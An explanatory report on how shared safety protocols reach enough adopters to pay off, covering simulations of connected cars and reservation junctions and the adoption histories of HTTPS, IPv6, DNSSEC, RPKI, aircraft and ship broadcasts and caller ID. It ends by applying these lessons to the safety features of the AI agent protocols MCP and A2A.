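Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio to ordinary adaptive cruise control. The car ahead transmits its speed and acceleration, so the car behind can respond to braking almost at once and follow more closely, which lets more cars fit on the same road. If the car ahead has no radio, the car behind must keep a longer gap.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect on capacity. Suppose every car stays 1.5 seconds behind the one ahead, except that an equipped car following another equipped car stays 0.6 seconds behind. Suppose also that each car's length and a small minimum gap add 0.25 seconds. If a share p of cars are equipped and they are scattered at random, a share p² of all cars can follow 0.6 seconds behind. The average time between cars is then 1.75 − 0.9p² seconds, so a lane carries 3,600/(1.75 − 0.9p²) cars an hour.

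| Share of cars equipped | Share able to follow closely | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2,060 |
| 20% | 4% | 2,100 |
| 40% | 16% | 2,240 |
| 60% | 36% | 2,520 |
| 80% | 64% | 3,070 |
| 100% | 100% | 4,240 |

Equipping the first fifth of cars with the system lets each lane carry about 40 more cars an hour, while equipping the last fifth adds nearly 1,200.

Steven Shladover and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found much the same in a simulation, published in 2012, of a crowded single-lane motorway 6.5 kilometres long. Capacity rose from about 2,000 cars an hour to nearly 4,000 when every car had the cooperative system, and most of the increase came after a high share of cars had it. Ordinary adaptive cruise control made little difference however many cars used it, because drivers chose gaps similar to those they kept when driving without it.

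They also tested a cheap way to get the benefit earlier. Some human-driven cars carried a simple transmitter that let an equipped car follow them closely. In the rough model above, if every human-driven car has a transmitter, the share of cars that can follow closely is p instead of p². With 20% of cars equipped, capacity then rises by 11% instead of 2%. Drivers have little reason to fit the transmitter, though, because it does nothing for the car that carries it.

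Grouping equipped cars also helps, but only once there are enough of them. In this model, when 40% of cars on a four-lane road have the system, mixing them randomly with other traffic raises capacity by 9%, while giving them their own lane raises it by 25%. If only 10% have it, the reserved lane is mostly empty and the road carries 17% fewer cars than before. The reserved lane breaks even at 25% adoption, because below that the equipped cars can't fill it even to its ordinary capacity.

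### When messages get lost

Most of these simulations assume that every message arrives. *Can Connected Autonomous Vehicles really improve mixed traffic efficiency in realistic scenarios?* (Garg, Johnston and Bouroche, 2021) compares runs in which every message arrived with runs in which 70% were lost. It uses real traffic data to simulate half an hour of the morning rush on a 7-kilometre stretch of the M50 motorway in Ireland.

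| Share of cars equipped | Change in travel time, no messages lost | Change in travel time, 70% lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.4% | +1.6% |
| 40% | −8.0% | −3.7% |
| 70% | −10.6% | −1.1% |

Losing messages eliminated about half the gain at a 40% share and nearly all of it at 70%. A car that loses contact with the one ahead returns to ordinary cruise control and a longer gap, so it behaves much like a car that never had the system. Counting cars with radios can therefore badly overstate effective adoption.

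The slight slowdown at 20% could be chance, because Garg and colleagues appear to have run each scenario only once. But they note that earlier studies also tended to find worse traffic at shares below about 25% and clear improvement from about 40%. They add that such results depend heavily on how the simulation models driving. An automated car with a cautious gap setting takes up more road than the human-driven car it replaces, and at low shares it rarely meets another equipped car that would let it shorten that gap.

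### A junction without traffic lights

In 2004, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed replacing traffic lights with a reservation system. An approaching car radios a request with its arrival time, speed and lane. A computer at the junction divides the road surface into small squares and simulates the car's path across them. It approves the request if no other car has reserved any square on that path for the same time. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and tries again.

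In simulations where a computer gave cars reservations to cross an intersection, cars crossed from all directions with only small gaps between them and waited far less than they would at traffic lights. The system works only if the computer can predict where every car will be. A human driver can't make a reservation or follow one to within a fraction of a second, and one unexpected car could hit several others.

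This makes the original design a weakest-link protocol. Suppose ten cars are near the junction at any time. If 90% of all cars are automated, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten has a human driver. At 99% automation, the chance is still about 10%.

Dresner and Stone later changed the design to admit human drivers. The junction keeps its traffic lights, which people obey. The computer treats any path with a green light as occupied, whether or not a car is there, because it can't predict what a human driver will do. An automated car facing a red light can still request a reservation, and goes through if its path stays clear of every path with a green light.

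When many drivers are human, the lights have to stay green for long periods in several lanes, which leaves few openings for automated cars. When human drivers become rare, the lights can turn green for one lane at a time, leaving most of the junction to automated cars. Stone's group later concluded that this version did little better than ordinary traffic lights until roughly 90% of cars were automated. Another version uses sensors to check whether human drivers are present in the green lanes, and it can help when a much smaller share of cars is automated.

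The change still mattered a great deal when few cars were automated. It made the junction safe to open to everyone, and the owner of an automated car could occasionally get through on red even if nobody else had bought one. The original design could not have been used until human drivers were gone.

### Do the gains level off at 60%?

Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) report in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* that the benefits of automated cars grow until the cars make up about 60% of traffic, then level off. They simulated a four-way, twelve-lane junction where an AI system controlled the traffic lights. They ran the simulation 20 times at each of six adoption levels and counted red-light violations, near-collisions and hard braking as safety violations.

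| Share of automated cars | Change in safety violations | Change in total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −9.3% | −13.3% |
| 40% | −13.0% | −5.2% |
| 60% | −11.0% | −8.7% |
| 80% | −9.9% | −6.2% |
| 100% | −2.2% | −2.2% |

The table shows little sign of a turning point at 60%. Violations were lowest at 40% and delay was lowest at 20%. The 60% figure comes mainly from a combined score for the whole system. That score was less than 1% better at 60% than with no automated cars, and it was worst at 40%.

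The runs also varied a lot. If they were independent and automated cars had no effect, a difference in violations as large as the one at 40% would still occur about one time in ten. The smaller difference at 20% is even weaker evidence.

Sekar and Nezamoddini suggest that fully automated traffic may suffer from too much coordination, which could explain why violations rose again at 100%. That is possible, but elsewhere in the paper they report that going from no automated cars to all automated cars cut delay by 66%, compared with 2% here. Until someone explains the gap, it seems safer to conclude only that a moderate share of automated cars may help at a junction like this one, and the 60% figure is not a sound basis for planning a rollout.

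### When a few automated cars cause more conflicts

Some studies find that a small share makes things worse. *CoTV* (Guo, Cheng and Wang, 2022) cites simulations by Maxime Guériau and Ivana Dusparic in which shares below 10% led to more conflicts between vehicles on city streets. Shares of 20–40% were enough for nearly the greatest improvement.

The thresholds are only approximate. Guériau and Dusparic simulated shares of 2.5%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 70%, so "below 10%" is based on just the first two, and the change from harm to benefit could come anywhere between 7% and 20%.

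An early rise in conflicts is plausible, though. A human driver may expect the car ahead to roll through an amber light, but an automated car stops. As with the yielding rule discussed earlier, the harm from mixed meetings outweighs the benefits until there are enough adopters. In that model, the benefits match the harm at a 10% share only if a meeting between two adopters does 18 times as much good as a mixed meeting does harm. So if the simulations are right, mixed meetings on city streets are only slightly worse than meetings between two human drivers, and they cause net harm at first because meetings between two automated cars are too rare to make up for it.

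### When extra capacity makes journeys longer

Automated cars can also cause delay even when they drive well. Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, studied road networks where automated cars follow one another closely and all drivers choose their own fastest route. They proved that replacing human-driven cars with automated ones can increase total delay across the network, even though it raises the capacity of individual roads.

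The cause resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

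A shortcut connects the two narrow roads but takes 25 minutes because it is congested. A driver who used it would also need 20 + 25 + 20 = 65 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch to it. Suppose automated cars improve the flow on the shortcut and cut its travel time to 15 minutes. Drivers switch to it until all routes take equally long, which happens when 2,000 use it. Each narrow road then carries 3,000 cars and takes 30 minutes. Every journey now takes 75 minutes, ten more than before, and no driver can save time by changing route.

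Mehr and Horowitz also showed that more automated cars never increase total delay if all traffic has the same start and destination and automation raises capacity in the same proportion on every road. Real cities don't meet those conditions, but they won't necessarily see longer delays. The proof that delays can increase doesn't establish how often they do.

Coordination can reverse the result. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras, 2019) assumes that one operator routes all automated cars to minimise their total travel time, while each human driver still takes the route that is fastest for them. In tests on a small Braess network and part of the road network of eastern Massachusetts, both automated cars and human drivers saved time, even when automated cars were a small share of traffic.

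An operator with many cars accounts for the delay they cause one another, which individual drivers ignore. This suggests that the harm in Mehr and Horowitz's proof comes more from selfish route choices than from automation, though the comparison is imperfect. Houshmand and colleagues did not assume that automated cars follow more closely, and they gave the operator full knowledge of where everyone was going.

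### How far to trust simulations on safety

Nearly all the evidence on higher shares of connected and automated cars comes from simulation, because these cars don't make up half the traffic on any real road. Road tests usually involve only a few cars. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate that it would take billions of kilometres of driving to show with confidence that an automated car is safe.

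Simulations are reasonably good at predicting capacity, which depends mostly on the gaps between cars. They are much less reliable on crashes. Standard models of human driving are built to keep a safe distance, so simulated drivers rarely crash unless the programmer adds mistakes such as looking at a phone. Researchers therefore count situations that look dangerous. Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, say that only a few studies have assessed the effect of connected automated cars on safety at all, and describe the usual substitutes for crashes:

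- Time headway is how long a car takes to reach the point where the car ahead is now.
- Time to collision is how long until the two cars hit each other if neither changes speed.
- Stopping distance headway is whether the gap is long enough for the car to stop if the one ahead brakes.

Time to collision and time headway can disagree badly. If two cars travel 5 metres apart at exactly 30 metres per second, time to collision indicates no danger, because the cars will never collide if their speeds stay constant. But their time headway is a sixth of a second, which is dangerously short. A study can therefore find that the same change improves or worsens safety, depending on the measure used.

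Automation makes the problem worse because the danger of a given gap depends on how quickly the driver or car reacts. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 45 metres before braking, while an automated car that receives a message and reacts in a tenth of a second would travel 3 metres. Counting short gaps as near-misses would make an automated car with a working radio look far more dangerous than it is.

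These measures also mostly concern rear-end collisions and reveal little about a pedestrian stepping out, a hacked message or a software fault that affects thousands of cars at once. Even if the 9.3% and 13.0% reductions in violations at Sekar and Nezamoddini's junction are real, they do not show that injuries would fall. Sekar and Nezamoddini also assumed perfect communication, which the M50 simulation suggests is optimistic.

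### Designing for a low share

The designs that work at low adoption benefit their first users and stay safe without anyone else's cooperation. Hayat and colleagues' controller, for example, calculates three accelerations and always uses the lowest. One keeps the car safe, one moves it towards the target speed, and one anticipates the car ahead. The safe value allows for the possibility that the car ahead could brake as hard as it can at any moment, so it doesn't depend on whether that car is automated or what its driver intends.

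The controller also had to handle failures that no agreement could have prevented. The radar stopped detecting the car ahead several times during the test, and other drivers sometimes cut in so closely that the system switched itself off and the human driver took over. The controller could keep working without traffic data from the central computer by estimating a steady speed from the movements of the car ahead.

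When the car ahead slows, braking gently keeps the traffic behind smoother but raises the risk of hitting the car in front. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (Zhao, Molnar and Yu, 2024) addresses this conflict with a safety filter, which changes the smoothing controller's commands only when they would be dangerous, and then as little as possible. The paper simulates two automated cars with human-driven cars between them. If none of the human-driven cars has a radio, the automated cars respond only to each other and to what their own sensors detect. Each human-driven car with a radio gives them more information, so the benefit grows gradually as more cars have radios.

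Accommodating non-adopters makes these systems less efficient. Dresner and Stone's junction loses most of its advantage while it has to keep paths clear for human drivers, and a cruise control that falls back to a longer gap loses the extra capacity of a shorter one. Accommodation also reduces the pressure to adopt, since people without the equipment can carry on as before. On the road this seems clearly worth it, because the alternative is a system that can't start until everyone has joined.

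Choosing a fallback is harder for AI agents, because an impostor has good reason to leave its messages unsigned, whereas a driver gains little by pretending that a car has no radio. An agent therefore has to give less access to a counterpart that can't prove who it is, much as a car keeps a cautious following distance behind one without a radio, rather than skip the checks and grant the usual access.

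## How did other shared safety protocols reach most of their users?

Car-to-car radio never reached more than a tiny share of American cars, but several protocols with a similar problem have reached most of their users. Browsers now load nearly all web pages over an encrypted connection, and large ships broadcast their positions to one another. Other protocols are still spreading slowly. For example, the current version of signed domain names dates from 2005, but about 7% of domains use it.

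The table compares eight cases. Times are counted from the law or treaty where there was one, and otherwise from the finished standard or first deployment. The shares measure different things (users, pages, phone calls), so only large differences between them mean much.

| Protocol | Share reached | Time taken | Gain for a lone early adopter | What moved the laggards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP (the internet's basic protocols) | All computers on the network, 1983 | 16 months | Low | The network's managers disabled the old protocol |
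| HTTPS (web encryption) | 95–99% of pages loaded in Chrome, 2020 | 20 years | High for shops, low for most other sites | Free certificates and browser warnings |
| IPv6 (internet addresses) | 42–50% of users, 2026 | 28 years | Low, except for new networks | Shortage of old addresses |
| RPKI (internet routes) | Almost 60% of address blocks signed, 2025 | 16 years | Low | Easy signing, and large networks that reject bad routes |
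| DNSSEC (domain names) | 7% of domains signed, 2025 | 20 years | Low | Discounts and automatic signing, in some places |
| ADS-B (aircraft positions) | Roughly 100,000 US aircraft, 2020 | 10 years | Moderate | Legal deadline |
| AIS (ship positions) | Most large merchant ships, 2005 | 4 years | Moderate | Treaty deadline |
| STIR/SHAKEN (caller ID) | About 40% of calls between carriers arrive signed, 2024 | 4 years | Low | Legal deadline |

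### The switch to TCP/IP

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department funded. Its first protocol, NCP, was designed for a single uniform network and could not handle the radio and satellite links that the department was adding. Researchers finished the replacement, TCP/IP, in September 1981. A computer that used only TCP/IP could not communicate directly with one that used only NCP, so nobody had much reason to switch first.

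*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required every organisation to start switching its computers from NCP to TCP by 1 January 1982 and finish by 1 January 1983. Until then, relay computers would pass traffic between the two protocols, and Postel expected most computers to run both for a while. Relays like these normally let people put off switching, but these had an end date. The network's managers blocked NCP for a day in mid-1982, and later for two days, to show that they were serious. They disabled it for good on 1 January 1983.

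This worked because ARPANET had only a few hundred computers and one sponsor that could cut them off. Governments then tried to replace TCP/IP with OSI, a set of protocols from the official international standards bodies. Bucknall and colleagues describe how OSI had the support of the European Community and of large companies such as IBM, yet by the early 1990s many of its own committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. This was much weaker than switching off the old protocol would have been, because agencies could buy the equipment and keep using TCP/IP.

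TCP/IP was not a security upgrade, and it gave computers no way to check that a message came from its stated source address. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Most of the internet protocols below are attempts to fix gaps like this.

Bucknall and colleagues use the history of HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI to argue that such repairs are slow even after the technology works. Some obstacles are practical, such as the need to install the secure version without breaking the old one. Others are economic, because each adopter gains little until the rest follow.

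### Web encryption

The original web protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone on the same café Wi-Fi can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires the browser to check a certificate, a signed document showing that the server belongs to the site in the address bar.

Browsers supported HTTPS from the mid-1990s, before engineers published the standard in 2000. A shop that bought a certificate could therefore protect its customers' card numbers from the first day, whatever other sites did. Visa and Mastercard also required online merchants to use HTTPS.

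Most sites took no payments and so didn't set up HTTPS. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) put the number of certificates at under 300,000, when .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and was difficult to install.

HTTPS adoption then rose quickly, from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome, Google's browser, in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). The share had passed half by November 2016 (Chromium Blog, *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!*, 2016).

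Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes:

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gave away certificates and automated their installation.
- Browsers began to warn people about insecure sites. Chrome put "Not secure" beside HTTP pages that asked for passwords in January 2017, and beside all HTTP pages in July 2018.
- The US government required every federal website to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

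The federal requirement probably did the least, since federal sites account for a small part of most people's browsing. The other two explanations are more convincing, but neither accounts for the 30–45% of page loads that already used HTTPS in 2015. Those came largely from a few giant companies, such as Google and Facebook, which had switched years earlier. Counting page loads also makes adoption look broader than it was. In 2017, more than half of page loads were encrypted, but half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default.

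HTTPS took 20 years to reach most of its users, mostly because of cost and inconvenience, even though it was a much easier problem than car-to-car radio. A site could adopt it without other sites doing the same, and the few companies that made browsers supported it before the standard was finished.

### When it becomes safe to refuse

Protocols that prove identity face a second obstacle to adoption. Much of their protection, like that of signed messages between agents, comes from refusing anything unsigned. Ozment and Schechter point out that this cuts the receiver off from every honest sender who hasn't adopted the protocol.

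A rough calculation shows how high adoption may have to be before it makes sense to refuse unsigned messages. Let f be the share of messages that are forged, d the harm from a forgery relative to the value of an honest message, and p the share of honest senders who sign. Refusal does more good than harm when fd is greater than (1 − f)(1 − p). If 1% of messages are forged and each does ten times as much harm as an honest message does good, p has to exceed about 90%. If the harm only equals the good, p has to exceed about 99%.

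HTTPS has only recently reached most of its users. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs just one insecure connection, so even a small share of insecure connections is dangerous. Many sites still accept an HTTP request and immediately redirect it to HTTPS, which gives an attacker an opening the user never sees.

Chrome added an optional warning before insecure connections in 2022. When Google tested it as the default for public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning was on for all users. At 40% HTTPS adoption, the same warning would have appeared on most new sites people visited, and they would soon have learned to ignore it.

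Users can still click through the warning, and it doesn't cover private addresses such as a home router's settings page. Millions of routers share addresses like 192.168.0.1, which nobody owns, so certificate authorities can't easily issue certificates for them.

Google, which makes the most popular browser, can also set deadlines for the rest of the web. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives 15 March 2027 as the date when Google intends Chrome to stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key, because of the threat from new attacks. Chrome will hide sites that still depend on those keys behind a full-page warning. This is the closest thing the modern web has to ARPANET's cut-off date.

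SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, avoided the problem of refusal. It replaced older programs that sent passwords unencrypted. The SSH program stores each server's key after the first connection and checks for the same key next time. This works well because people mostly log in to the same few servers.

Ozment and Schechter give two other reasons for SSH's success. The new command worked much like the ones it replaced, and an organisation that switched its own staff and servers got nearly all the benefit immediately. SSH is a security retrofit that spread without a law or a subsidy, and it isn't among Bucknall and colleagues' four main examples.

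### IPv6

Every device that connects to the internet needs an address. The original system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and IPv6, standardised in 1998, has vastly more. IPv6 mainly relieves a shortage of addresses, so it is a weaker test of an argument about security.

A device that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run and pay for both. Operators that stayed on IPv4 dealt with the shortage of addresses by having many customers share one.

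Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) reports that 50.10% of Google's users connected over IPv6 on 28 March 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. APNIC suggests treating the two numbers as a likely range.

APNIC rejects the view that this is a failure. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 networks and reasonably wanted to recoup that investment. Newer companies had no such investment, and some, such as Reliance Jio in India, built their mobile networks around IPv6 because it was cheaper to run.

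That seems a fair defence of the providers, and it also helps explain why IPv6 never took off suddenly. Services now translate between IPv4 and IPv6 well enough that most people never notice which one they are using. Each new IPv6 user therefore gives others little extra reason to adopt it, and adoption depends mostly on each network's own costs. Translation made IPv6 usable when few people had it, but also removed most of the pressure to complete the switch.

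### Signed domain names

When someone types a web address, their computer gets the matching numerical address from a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). An attacker who forges the answer can send them to the wrong server. DNSSEC lets a domain's owner sign its directory entries. The server that does the lookup for the user, usually run by an internet provider, checks the signature through a chain in which the top of the directory authenticates .com, and .com authenticates example.com.

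DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and the resolver checks the signature. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts the 2025 rate of signature checking at 36% and the share of domains that are signed and properly linked to the level above at 7%. At those rates, only about 2.5% of lookups would be protected if people looked up all domains equally often.

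Signing also carries a risk that unsigned sites avoid. If a signature expires or someone enters the wrong key, users whose providers check signatures can't reach the site. HTTPS has also reduced the benefit of signing, because a fake server normally can't show the right certificate even if a forged DNS answer sends people to it. Signing still has some benefit, since the authorities that issue certificates rely on DNS to check who controls a site.

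The best evidence on what holds owners back is *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025). Of the 287.6 million domains scanned, 5.5% had working signatures, up from about 1% or less in a 2017 study. Another 3.1 million had signatures that did nothing, because nobody had passed the necessary record up to the parent domain. Owners often have to copy that record by hand from one company's website to another's.

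The share of domains with working DNSSEC signatures varied widely between companies. It was 0.2% at GoDaddy, the largest, but 45% at Google's former domain business and 44% at the French company OVH, both of which turn DNSSEC on by default. Their customers may differ from GoDaddy's in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 200 times. All three companies used the same protocol, and the same share of providers checked signatures.

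Small payments seem to work too. The Swiss .ch registry gives companies that sell domain names a discount of 1 franc a year for each name signed with DNSSEC. Swiss companies are heavily over-represented among those that have automated the process. Hardly any individual owner would learn about DNSSEC to save a franc, but a company with 100,000 names would save 100,000 francs a year, which can pay for the engineering. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of Dutch .nl names were signed, apparently helped by similar incentives.

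The same approach is harder for .com, which has 42% of the world's domains. Its registry needs approval from ICANN, which oversees domain names, to automate the link between levels. Engineers have now published common guidelines that should make approval easier.

### Route validation

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce to one another the blocks of addresses they can reach. The protocol they use, BGP, has no built-in way to check these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country, but it accidentally announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world and made the site unreachable for about two hours.

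Under RPKI, the holder of an address block signs a record naming the network allowed to announce it. Other networks check announcements against these records and reject those that don't match. A record protects the holder only if other networks check it, and checking helps only with blocks that have one.

*SoK* (2024), a review of research on RPKI, describes RPKI adoption as a circular problem, with operators waiting to deploy it because so few others have. *Let the Market Drive Deployment* points out that the internet also has no central body that can make every network adopt a secure routing protocol.

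Even so, signing has spread. It covered about 12.6% of IPv4 address blocks in 2019, and *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) puts coverage of all address blocks at almost 60%. Signing takes little effort because the regional registries that allocate addresses offer it as a hosted service.

Checking lags well behind signing. *Pruning the Tree* (2025) estimates that if every network signed and checked, the amount of signed data would double, but the number of servers doing the checking would rise fivefold. This implies that only about a fifth of networks were checking in April 2025. According to *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025), the main obstacle is fear of losing traffic. If an address holder makes a mistake in a record, a network that checks will reject a legitimate route, and its customers will lose access to a site they could have reached through a competitor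 that doesn't check.

Route checks by a fifth of networks are more useful than they sound, because networks differ greatly in size. When a large carrier rejects a false route, it also stops that route from spreading to the smaller networks that rely on the carrier. RPKI therefore needs a modest number of large companies to check routes, while DNSSEC needs action on behalf of hundreds of millions of domains. This is probably one reason RPKI has got further in less time. RPKI still has a serious gap, because an attacker can pass the check by putting the rightful network's number at the end of a false route.

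### Aircraft broadcasts

With ADS-B, the protocol most similar to V2V, an aircraft broadcasts its identity, satellite position, altitude and speed about once a second. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring aircraft to do this from 1 January 2020 in most controlled US airspace, including the areas around the busiest airports and nearly all airspace above 10,000 feet.

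By the deadline, roughly 100,000 US aircraft had the equipment, including nearly all airliners. Owners of small aircraft typically paid a few thousand dollars, far more than the $135–301 that NHTSA expected V2V to cost per car. Many waited until the last two years, and the FAA offered some of them a $500 rebate to install it sooner.

Several differences from V2V helped. The FAA could keep aircraft without the equipment out of the airspace, so its rule covered old aircraft as well as new ones, while NHTSA's proposal covered only new cars.

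The FAA also paid for a national network of ground stations, which it finished in 2014. The network made ADS-B useful to the first buyers. Controllers could use an aircraft's broadcasts even if no other aircraft had ADS-B. A pilot with a receiver got free weather reports and, in many areas, the positions of unequipped aircraft that showed up on radar.

ADS-B has two incompatible radio standards, one of them meant mainly for small aircraft. Ground stations receive messages on each and rebroadcast them on the other, though this works only within range of a station. Carmakers never had a converter like this for DSRC and C-V2X.

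The rule has gaps. It exempts many gliders and balloons, applies only in certain airspace, and requires aircraft to broadcast but not to receive. Government aircraft can also switch off their broadcasts on sensitive missions. In January 2025, an Army helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The missing broadcast doesn't explain the crash by itself, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and the airliner had no ADS-B receiver. The airliner was broadcasting, so a receiver in the helicopter could have shown its crew where the airliner was. A receiver in the airliner might also have shown the helicopter, since ground stations in many areas pass on radar positions.

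ADS-B messages also carry no signature, so anyone with the right transmitter can report an aircraft that doesn't exist. Controllers can compare the broadcasts with radar, but a small aircraft's receiver usually can't.

### Ship broadcasts

Ships have a similar system called AIS. Under a treaty change that governments agreed in 2000, all passenger ships and most large cargo ships must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments brought the deadline for most ships forward to the end of 2004. Port inspectors can detain ships that don't comply, so owners have a strong reason to fit the equipment.

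Ships fitted with AIS don't always leave it on. Captains may switch it off where they fear pirates, and some tankers switch it off or broadcast false positions to hide trade that breaks sanctions. The treaty rule doesn't cover most fishing boats. Fernando Paolo of the research group Global Fishing Watch and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS signals from 2017 to 2021. They found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessels were not publicly tracked.

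*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests AIS as a model for making AI agents visible. AIS is good at preventing accidents between ships that want to avoid each other, since both benefit from being seen, but it is much worse at catching a ship that has something to hide unless someone is also watching by radar or satellite.

### Caller ID

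Phone scammers often fake the number that appears on the screen. With STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the number and states how sure it is that the caller has the right to use it, and the recipient's company checks the signature. After Congress passed a law in 2019, the FCC required large phone companies to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and gave many smaller ones until 2022 or 2023.

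Calls often pass through several companies. Older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, so a single old connection removes it even if the companies at both ends have complied. Figures from TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, suggest that only about 40% of calls between carriers arrived with a signature in 2024.

Calls can lose their caller-authentication signatures at each connection, and the losses multiply, as they do when a stop signal passes down a chain of agents. If each of three connections preserved a hypothetical 75% of signatures, only 42% would get through. The original caller-authentication rule left out old phone equipment, and in 2025 the FCC proposed extending the requirement to it.

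A signature also doesn't mean that the caller is honest, because scammers can rent real numbers and a careless phone company may vouch for them. The FCC therefore keeps a database of phone companies that have filed plans to prevent illegal calls, and other companies must refuse calls that come directly from any company not listed. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database. Cutting off companies that break the rules is practical even at 40% adoption, when refusing every unsigned call would not be.

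### Does the argument about retrofitting hold up?

Bucknall and colleagues are right that a working design is nowhere near enough. HTTPS and IPv6 fit their account well. Their claim that the technology already worked is less convincing for DNSSEC and RPKI, where some of the delay came from unfinished engineering. Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006 that the operator of .com probably lacked the server memory to sign all its records. The top of the DNS directory wasn't signed until 2010, and .com wasn't signed until 2011, so before then nobody could check a .com owner's signature through a complete chain. RPKI was still only a test system in 2010.

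The argument also combines two obstacles that need different solutions. Free certificates helped HTTPS because a site's main problem was the cost and trouble of getting one. A free tool would do less for a network operator that avoids checking routes for fear of losing customers to competitors that don't check. DNSSEC has both problems, but the gap between GoDaddy and OVH suggests that inconvenience is the larger one for domain owners. If so, the usual description of DNSSEC as a collective action problem is somewhat misleading.

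Legal deadlines worked best where someone could exclude those who didn't comply. The FAA can keep aircraft out of its airspace, and port inspectors can hold a ship. The rules for authenticating caller ID also had a deadline, but they exempted older phone equipment that can't pass the authentication data along. The OSI networking protocols had official backing but no cut-off, and they failed to gain wide adoption.

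Eight cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters. The cases with a strong gatekeeper also tended to have a deadline, few operators or public money, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. The eight cases are also famous, so they leave out protocols that failed early and those that spread so easily that nobody wrote about them. Different examples could change the conclusions, as SSH does.

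We also can't compare today's internet with one that had security from the start. Retrofitting security was slow, but building it in might not have been quicker overall. If TCP/IP had been more secure but also more expensive and complicated, people might have chosen something else, much as they passed over OSI.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that the comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because public money supported the internet over decades while companies developed agent protocols in months. The 20 years HTTPS took to spread is therefore a poor forecast for agents. Faster growth could bring a security feature to most users sooner if the feature is on by default, but it could also leave far more insecure software to replace.

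## Which safety features do agent protocols have, and who uses them?

Few of the safety features in today's agent protocols are compulsory. Developers can sign an agent's description, require a login and limit what each caller may do, but an agent with none of these features can still comply with MCP and A2A. MCP is widely used, while A2A is still rare on the open internet. Agents and tools that use either protocol are much easier to count than those that use its safety features.

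Suppose an employee asks their company's AI assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon. The assistant finds another firm's booking agent and gives it the job through A2A. The booking agent then looks up rooms with a tool it reaches through MCP.

| Step | Safety check | Required? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the booking agent | Encrypted connection | Yes, in production | A standard registry of agents |
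| Check its description | Signature | No | Proof that the signer is trustworthy |
| Get permission to use it | Login | Only if the agent's description lists one | The identity of the employee |
| Hand over the task | Pause for further approval | No | A record of where the answer came from |
| Call a tool over the internet | Access token | No, but strict rules apply to those who use it | A check on what the tool really does |
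| Call a tool on the same computer | None in the protocol | No | A limit on what the tool can reach |

### Finding the booking agent and checking its card

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its name, skills and web address. The assistant normally looks for the card at a fixed location on the booking firm's website. It can also get the card from a registry or from its own settings, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols.

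*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card. Eight are required and cover basics such as the agent's name, skills and data formats. The fields for login methods and signatures are optional.

To sign a card, the booking firm first puts it into a standard layout, so that the same content always produces the same text, and then signs that text. The assistant rebuilds the text from the card it received and checks the signature against it. If somebody has changed the web address on the card, the check fails.

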